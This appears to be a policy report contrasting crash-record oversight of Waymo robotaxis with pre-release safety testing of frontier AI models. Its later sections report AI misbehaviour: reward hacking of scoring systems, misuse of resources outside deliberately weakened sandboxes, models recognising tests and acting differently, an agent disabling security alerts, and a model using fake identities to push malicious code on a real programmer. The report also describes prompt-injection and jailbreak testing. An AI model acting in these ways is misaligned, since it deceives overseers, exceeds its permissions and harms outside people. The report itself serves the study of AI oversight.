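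Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Three months earlier the total was just over 220 million, according to Waymo (2026). At that pace, it would have reached about 350 million by the end of November.

This does not settle the question, because the 275 million figure applies only to a record without deaths. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents, lists one death in the 2025 reports, from a collision in San Francisco that January. A speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes people killed by other drivers. With one death on the record, the same method requires about 435 million miles.

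The human rate is also in the wrong units. It divides deaths by the miles that all vehicles drive, although many fatal crashes involve two or more vehicles. A fleet's record includes every fatal crash that any of its cars is in, so it should be compared with how often human-driven vehicles are in fatal crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 such cases in about 222 billion miles of driving in Waymo's cities, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, twice the figure Kalra and Paddock used.

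At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a 6 per cent chance of being in two or fewer. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare them sooner. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles in 2025, with the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same methods to its longer record. These are its figures to June 2026, with totals worked out from its published rates and percentages:

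| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and the Waymo is probably the car in front in most of those, so better software can do only so much to prevent them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal reports from all the driverless companies. In the more severe rear-end crashes, other drivers hit the driverless car from behind about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle ahead.

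Teoh's team at IIHS checked Waymo's record independently, though their study has not yet completed peer review. The main difficulty was that companies had to report the slightest contact, while human drivers often do not report even crashes with injuries. Three researchers read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found that 22 per cent met this standard, including 64 crashes that involved driverless Waymos. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, the driverless Waymos had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent).

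The estimates for smaller categories are much less certain. Waymos had slightly more crashes with cyclists per mile than human drivers did, but they had only three such crashes, and the data are consistent with anything from 62 per cent fewer to almost four times as many. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was also 3 per cent higher than the human rate, based on just two crashes.

### Which humans, on which roads?

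Because nobody randomly assigns trips to Waymo or human drivers, researchers have to choose a human benchmark, and the benchmarks they choose can differ by a factor of five. The table shows IIHS's and Waymo's estimates of human drivers' injury crashes per million miles in the same cities. Waymo assumes that human drivers fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes, so the middle column applies the same correction to the IIHS figures.

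| | IIHS | IIHS, corrected | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

The correction explains almost all of the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but very little of it in San Francisco. IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and to have more crashes. That adjustment is reasonable, but it means the claimed 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on how Waymo calculated the benchmark. Waymo's rate is still between 47 and 63 per cent lower in every city, even against the uncorrected IIHS figures, which favour human drivers.

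People also dispute whether the average driver is the right standard. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls being safer than humans "better than nothing" but still an unlivable standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Teoh and colleagues consider it equally legitimate to compare driverless cars with average drivers or careful ones, but nobody can calculate careful drivers' crash rate directly without knowing how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Driverless cars can, however, be compared with newer cars driven by humans. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models, and 92 per cent fewer than human drivers in general. The safety features of newer cars therefore account for little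 of Waymo's advantage.

The record also covers only certain roads and weather. Analysts object that the cars use only city roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, where the company has driven few miles, and covers cities that get almost no snow.

Driverless cars are often empty, so their crashes may involve fewer people who could be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes IIHS counted, 31 involved empty cars. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the more severe driverless crashes, against 66 per cent of comparable human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the first figure to 44 per cent and closed about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle are also 82 per cent less common. This is good evidence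 of a lower crash rate, but it does not show how badly passengers would have been hurt.

### Software that changes while the miles add up

In December 2023, two Waymos in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the software wrongly predicted its path. Waymo corrected the software over the next few weeks and recalled the old version in February 2024, by which time no car was using it. The miles driven on that version still count towards Waymo's record.

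Waymo pools the miles driven on all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few for each. It points out that safety researchers also pool different manufacturers' versions of features such as automatic braking, and that recent miles make up most of the total. But a software update differs from a new model of brake because a single release can change how every car in the fleet behaves on the same day.

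Crash records can reveal some of these changes quickly. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would show that a new release was safer than they are. Waymo drives that far in less than a month. If an update doubled the rate of all injury crashes, that would probably also be clear within a month. But Waymo's cars have had only three serious crashes in 271 million miles. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate after an update, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the company would need more than 700 million miles. That would take about three and a half years at its mid-2026 pace, and it would have replaced the release many times by then.

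### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, Waymos in Atlanta and Austin repeatedly drove past such buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and the Austin school district sent Waymo a letter listing 19 incidents. In one of them, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, a car passed the bus moments after a student crossed in front of it.

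Waymo updated the software in November and announced a recall covering more than 3,000 cars in December, but the school bus safety violations continued into January. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

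Nobody was hurt in these school bus violations, so they do not appear in the injury figures, which show Waymo to be exceptionally safe for pedestrians. Cameras on the buses recorded them. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on driverless car safety for about 30 years, suspects that more happened in places without cameras. He estimates that Austin had recorded 24 violations by about 200 Waymos, equivalent to 12 per cent of the fleet, compared with roughly 1 per cent of human drivers. This exaggerates the difference, since a taxi that works all day meets many more buses than a private car. Violations per bus encountered would be a fairer measure, but only Waymo could easily count the encounters.

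His comparison of repeat offences is more persuasive. About 98 per cent of the human drivers whom Austin ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second ticket. Waymo's cars in effect share one driver, which repeated the offence after two attempts at correction.

Koopman argues that a driverless car should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human in every specific situation, and that a good average doesn't excuse a clear failure in one of them. By contrast, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, says in Smart Cities Dive that the technology should be judged on data from millions of miles, not on "a single viral video" or an isolated incident.

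Taking Waymo's whole fleet off the road over the school bus incidents would probably have led to more injuries, if passengers had gone back to cars with human drivers. But a regulator can restrict a fleet without removing it. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo refused. A low overall injury rate is not an argument against that request, because pausing for those hours would have kept nearly all the safety benefit.

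Some failures involve no collision or traffic ticket. The Verge Today (2026) reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and that such delays rarely appear in the federal data. Crash records do not include patients who die because an ambulance arrives late.

### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

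Cruise's staff met officials the next day. They planned to play a video of the crash without explaining it, and did not tell the officials that the car had dragged the woman. Connection problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings. California's motor vehicle department said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and had heard about the rest from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. The department obtained a full copy on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars.

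Cruise's written reports to NHTSA had also left out the dragging. The company paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty and California's utilities commission $112,500. In a criminal case, it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid another $500,000. Losing its permits cost Cruise far more. In December 2024, General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis.

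A table of crashes would contain one entry for that night whether or not the car had dragged the woman, so the count was correct but did not show the most alarming thing the software had done. Regulators found out about the dragging because there was a video and two agencies compared what they knew.

Federal crash reports can have milder versions of the same problem because the companies write them. IIHS found redactions in nearly all the accounts, and some companies had removed theirs entirely. Jang used a language model to read the accounts and compared its answers with the reports' separate entries for the points of contact. Those entries showed the driverless car striking the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them, even though Jang had told it to rely on the points of contact. The wording of the accounts was enough to mislead a reader about which vehicle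 had hit the other, even if the accounts were not false.

### What regulators asked about the software

NHTSA asked about the inner workings of Waymo's software once the bus incidents made them relevant. Humanoid Liability reports that the agency requested documents on the software that detects school buses and on why the November update had failed, with answers due by 20 January 2026. Waymo explained in the recall that a car might stop for a bus, determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off again to get out of the way.

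Koopman says this doesn't match the videos, many of which show cars that never visibly slowed down. If the explanation leaves out much of the recorded behaviour, the fix may not cover that behaviour either. NHTSA could compare the explanation with the videos without understanding the neural networks, and its new investigation is meant to establish what caused the incidents after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, is also looking into them. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the board can investigate before anyone is hurt.

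Overseers have largely judged the fleet's overall safety without an explanation of how the driving system works. Waymo says it decides whether a release is safe enough using an internal "safety case", a structured argument with test results that it completes before deployment, and uses crash statistics as a later check. It does not need a federal regulator to approve the safety case before deploying the cars.

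### The strongest case for judging by results

Of the systems in this report, driverless cars come closest to meeting the conditions for outcome-based oversight. Regulators can count the harm itself, instead of a substitute such as extra heartbeats, and compare it with human drivers' record. Every mile in the data is real driving, so there is no separate official test for the software to detect, as Volkswagen's did. Bus cameras, police officers and injured people provide evidence that the company does not control. The results are also too large to be explained by any of the known disputes about the benchmark.

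Judging safety from crash records requires a great many miles. In 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public, its cars covered 74,000 miles there without a driver. Human drivers would have been in about 0.1 injury crashes over that distance, so a clean record would have been almost no evidence of safety. The decision to let the cars carry passengers had to rest on tests with safety drivers, simulations and the company's own judgment. The public was protected mainly by the small number of cars and the limited set of roads they used. Regulators face the same difficulty whenever Waymo moves onto faster or icier roads, because its record on city streets is weak evidence of how safely its cars will drive in those conditions.

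## Frontier AI models: testing before release

Waymo could start with a few cars on streets it had mapped and gradually build a crash record. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can't build a record the same way. They replace their models every few months, people use each model for thousands of different tasks, and the harms that worry governments most, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, have no record. Overseers therefore depend on tests before release and on rules about how companies manage risk.

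### Rules about process and rules about results

The EU has the most detailed rules in force. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Companies must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

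A code of practice describes how companies can comply. Its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats risk assessment as a multi-step process that continues throughout a model's life. One commitment deals only with how a company organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work and who provides assurance, and must give those people enough staff, money and computing power.

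These are process standards. A company can meet them without anyone having decided how often a model may fail, because the code leaves each company to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. Evaluations measure results, but neither the Act nor the code sets a pass mark. Only the duty to report incidents depends directly on what a model has done in the world.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* calls their title, "Simple request for information", misleading. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office can then evaluate a model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A provider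 that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar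 on Frontier AI* (2026).

No state has set a maximum failure rate for models. Each company writes its own framework, and an auditor who checks whether the company followed it is also checking the company's process.

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed one set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

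Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let the government block a model, but only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part. Politico published the draft in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress.

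### One safety test, step by step

Many safety tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. Stanovsky and colleagues used a well-known one called AIR-Bench, which works like this:

1. Researchers read government regulations and company policies, sort the forbidden uses into 314 categories, and write 5,694 requests that a safe model should refuse.
2. They send each request to the model and store the answer.
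3. A second AI model compares each answer with the scoring instructions for its category. It gives 1 for a proper refusal, 0 for a harmful answer and 0.5 for something in between.
4. The researchers average the scores, and a developer or regulator compares the average with earlier models or with a limit chosen in advance.

Stanovsky's team checked whether a score like this would change with trivial changes of wording. They took 160 requests, ten from each of 16 categories, and used software to present each one in 20 ways, changing the formatting and surrounding instructions but not the harmful content. They gave every version to 11 models that anyone can download and collected 35,200 answers. Qwen2-7B, for example, gave advice on smuggling cocaine under one wording and refused under another.

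For most of the models, scores on the best and worst wordings differed by at least 5 percentage points, and for Mixtral 8x7B they differed by 20. If a regulator required a score of 90 per cent, a model that averaged 85 could pass or fail depending on which wording the tester chose.

Some of this gap is probably noise. A model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, the scoring model makes mistakes, and the highest and lowest of 20 scores will differ a little even if wording has no effect. But when the team compared wordings in pairs, a typical model showed a statistically significant difference in 11 of 45 comparisons, compared with the two or three expected by chance alone.

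A car that passes a crash test at one speed should also protect its passengers at lower speeds, but nobody has found an equivalent of speed for a language model.

### Results from stronger models

The 11 models were small, with 7 to 70 billion numerical settings, and the strongest models of late 2026 are much harder to fool. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests models independently, hides malicious instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that these attacks succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against a downloadable Nvidia model. On a separate measure, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task at a rate of 0.8 per cent, compared with 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A result for one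 current model therefore gives little idea of how another will do.

Applying test results to a released model remains a problem even as models improve. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that its experts needed several hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules, up from minutes for the previous generation. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The result of such a test depends on how long skilled people keep trying, and after release they can keep trying indefinitely.

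In its Siren test, published in November 2026, Anthropic gave its models routine tasks inside 26 sandboxes, closed digital spaces that limit what a program can reach. It had deliberately weakened the sandboxes and left something useful just outside each one. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 per cent, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. Anthropic had given the newer models extra training against this kind of behaviour.

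In Anthropic's tests, recent models looked or reached outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 per cent of more than 1,700 scenarios, but rarely misused what they found. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the rate fell to about 2 per cent or less when the instructions described the sandbox and its rules. Customers write many of those instructions after release, so a developer cannot test them all. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards it adds to its products, and Exame notes that the rates don't estimate how often such behaviour happens in everyday use.

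### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to replace scores like these with a certificate. A regulator would first publicly set the highest failure rate it will accept and the range of inputs to which that limit applies. For a car's emergency braking system, the range might cover pedestrians seen through glare, a scratched lens or ordinary sensor noise. The developer would then show by sampling, without anyone needing to look inside the system, that the failure rate within that range is below the limit. It would repeat the sampling after each significant update.

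Under the proposal, someone would have to decide in public how much risk is acceptable, which none of the laws above requires. The certificate would also be easy to challenge, because anyone with access to the system could repeat the sampling and might get a different answer.

The simplest way to test a model before release is to count its failures. By the rule of three, which is used in drug trials, about three million trials without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. A developer can run that many, but the trials must be independent and representative of real use. Asking 160 questions in 20 wordings each produces 3,200 answers, but if the model treats every wording of a question alike, they count as only 160 independent trials. If none of the answers were failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would then be about 1.9 per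 cent, rather than the 0.09 per cent that 3,200 independent trials would give.

Levy and Perl propose using RoMA, an existing method that needs fewer trials because it relies on an assumption about how the results are distributed. It makes many small random changes to an input and records how confident the system becomes in its most likely wrong answer. If these confidence levels follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a standard formula gives the chance that one will cross the danger threshold, even if none in the sample did.

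The estimate then depends on the far end of the curve, where there are no data. Suppose the danger line is six standard deviations above the average. The chance of crossing it is about one in a billion under the normal distribution, but about one in 3,500 under Student's *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has fatter tails. With 50 samples, a statistical test would often fail to tell the two curves apart.

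The paper reports that language models often fail this check when the changes imitate typing errors, and that the method then cannot support a formal certificate. Even so, it reports estimates within 0.17 percentage points of the true figure. That is accurate enough for these models, which failed about 5 or 6 per cent of the time. But 0.17 percentage points is 1,700 failures per million, and an error that size is far too large to confirm a limit of one in a million.

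For the braking system, Levy and Perl borrow a limit from aviation, where a catastrophic failure may happen no more than once in a billion flying hours. A related tool, gRoMA, averages RoMA's results over many images and uses a formula called Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the margin of error. For a margin of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, the number of images is

*n* ≈ ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

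At a million images a second, that would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl use the braking system as an illustration and have not run the test on a real one.

To meet aviation's limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, aircraft makers strictly control how engineers write and check software, and they understand the design well enough to provide backups. They do not confirm the limit by testing the software. In 1993 the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed that testing could not establish such low failure rates in any practical amount of time, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The aviation example therefore supports understanding how a system works more than it supports testing samples of its behavior.

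The certificate also does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range. This is reasonable for a camera, because nobody manipulates the sunlight to cause errors, but it is a serious gap for a chatbot, because some users search for the rare requests that make it fail. Even without such users, a chatbot that answered a billion messages a day and failed on one in a million would fail a thousand times a day. The proposal best suits a system with one defined task, where failures are fairly common and the regulator can describe the conditions of use.

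### Models that recognise tests

Sampling relies on a system behaving the same way in a test as in use. Volkswagen's defeat devices made its cars behave differently in emissions tests than on the road, and frontier models can also behave differently when tested.

On 2 December 2026 UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. It drew on tests that the institute ran before models were released. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than expected. In 96 per cent of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning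 that the evaluator was reading it.

A model may wonder whether it is being tested and still act no differently. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to distinguish awareness of a test from its effect on behaviour by using interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal activity. An AI investigator with these tools reviewed transcripts of the company's own safety audits, and an AI judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a definite choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave almost no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

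Without that information, a good test result is hard to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks but in only 0.1 per cent of tasks it identifies as tests. If it recognises 96 per cent of tests, testers will measure a rate of about 0.14 per cent, a seventh of the true one. Running more tests of the same kind would make the measurement more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

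Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with a strong tendency to reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this surprising, and its experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what the model thinks the test is about. Models that did better on the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for ranking them.

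A model may do more harm because it believes it is in a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left the internet connection on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it created fake identities and used them to persuade a real programmer to approve malicious code, as Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes.

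Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) then re-created the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, for reasons that did not hold up. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The team recommends that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

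Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of being tested (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)). Test scores cannot settle the question because either one would produce the same score.

### How this differs from the diesel case

Volkswagen's engineers wrote a table of distances into the engine software, and anyone who found it could see that its purpose was to recognise emissions tests. A frontier model could learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. Its training text includes a lot of writing about AI evaluations, and later training rewards it for doing well on tasks that resemble tests. An investigator might find no incriminating code, no engineer to call as a witness and nobody who intended to deceive the regulator.

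An unfamiliar driving cycle could have exposed Volkswagen's software, but a language model can recognize a test from any implausible detail, such as an invented company whose emails are too tidy. OpenAI says models may easily identify test settings as artificial even if those settings seemed realistic to the previous generation.

Testers have responded by making tests more lifelike. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The testers watched for sabotage of safety research and checked how well the models could tell a test from real use. UK AISI has also built a tool that imitates the conditions in which companies use models. In a later round, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage without being prompted. But UK AISI did not rule out sabotage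 in real work, because the models might have recognised the test and it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

OpenAI uses a method that resembles testing a car on the road. It takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. When a task involves operating software, another model simulates the software's replies, but inconsistencies in those replies can still reveal that the situation is artificial.

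### When waiting for results is too late

Regulators can wait and learn from results when each failure is small. They let Waymo's cars onto the road with little evidence because a few cars on a few streets could do only limited damage before anyone noticed a problem. California's SB 53 targets much larger harms, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Learning from results would mean waiting for such an incident to happen, and no company could pay compensation for a pandemic.

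A clean record is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose one way of managing AI carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and another carries a 0.1 per cent chance. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90 per cent under the first and 99 per cent under the second. Ten such years would hardly help a regulator tell the two apart, and no model stays in use that long. OpenAI accepts that some failures may be too rare to appear in ordinary use, or too serious to risk.

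Aviation authorities could set their limit of one in a billion partly because they knew how often aircraft crashed and why. Levy and Perl concede that AI has no historical record to base such a limit on.

The absence of catastrophes may mean that the risk is low, and a developer can fairly object that it cannot prove a disaster will never happen. When neither side can prove much, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under the bill that Anthropic circulated, the government would have to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. A risk of 1 per cent a year would be intolerable in a nuclear power station, yet a judge might reasonably say that it was not imminent. If the developer instead had to prove that the risk was below one in a million, no existing method could do so, and no frontier model would reach the market.

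A less absolute rule would require developers to produce evidence that they can obtain, such as evidence from near misses. The exercise in which Mythos 5 deceived a programmer did no catastrophic damage, but it revealed a kind of behaviour that could. Estimating the chance of a disaster from near misses still requires a theory of how one leads to the other, which is the difficulty that Coglianese and Nash described for nuclear accidents.

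### Outside audits and incident reports

By late 2026, outside testing was common but easy to avoid. The EU code requires companies to have independent evaluators test their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption depends partly on comparing benchmark scores, the kind of evidence that Stanovsky and colleagues found unreliable.

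Testing is voluntary in Britain. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the AI Security Institute. Anthropic had not bypassed the institute before, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). OpenAI has since announced that it will allow some form of evaluator to work inside the company (thezvi, *AI #197*).

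Outside evaluators can also cause harm. AISI connected Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose, and in other cases an outside testing company did so by mistake, after which models broke into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

Those cases also show that incident reports depend on somebody noticing the incident. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It discovered a fourth in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The fourth had happened in January, and New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is of little use when nobody knows about an incident for seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that after finding the fourth, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that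 looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious.

An outsider's request led indirectly to the discovery of the fourth break-in, which is a good reason to give evaluators raw records instead of the company's summary. The wider search is reassuring, but it used a Claude model to judge other Claude models, and outsiders must largely trust the result.

The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, which of them affected the EU, and what the companies have changed. It has also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, politicians and researchers argue that the most demanding European duties still rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing power itself.

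### Staged release

Under staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users before everyone else, much as Utah let doctors check an AI's first prescriptions. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, to selected organisations that could use it to repair their own software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

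Releasing the model to selected organisations first gave defenders time, which is valuable whether or not anyone understands the model. It produced less evidence about how safe the model would be after general release, because those organisations were not trying to misuse it. Developers also use new models before anyone else does. OpenAI says that when a user told one of its own agents not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, the agent mistook security alerts for messages and disabled them. An agent with access to a developer's computers can do damage before the first stage of a release begins.

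No US state law listed above requires stages, so a company can skip them, for example when a rival is about to release something better.

### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability might show whether a model that passed a test was behaving well or only recognising the test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of overseeing AI and argues that disclosure could remove the secrecy around a sentencing program such as COMPAS, but could not solve the problem of a model that detects its own evaluation, even if the overseer had all of the model's weights and training logs. Rost acknowledges that the comparison consists of one person's ratings of six cases. It also underestimates what an investigator can do with the weights.

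Researchers who have a model's weights can change its internal activity and watch what happens. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activity that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed when it appeared to recognise a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests, evidence that recognising them had made it look better than it was. cheema wants the same measurement for Mythos 5.2, and it does not require a full explanation of the network.

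The method depends on researchers finding the right activity. If a model represents a test in several ways and they suppress only one, it may still recognise tests, and its unchanged behaviour will look reassuring. Suppressing activity can also disturb something unrelated to tests and make the model behave oddly. Interpretability in 2026 is therefore more like the FDA's "plausible mechanism" than the engine code that exposed Volkswagen. It can strengthen or weaken confidence in a test result, but it cannot replace the test.

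No law described here requires such evidence before release. Companies choose which internal measurements to publish, and outside evaluators need access to the weights to repeat them. The European AI Office can demand access to a model to evaluate it, but by early December 2026 the only formal steps it had announced were requests for information.
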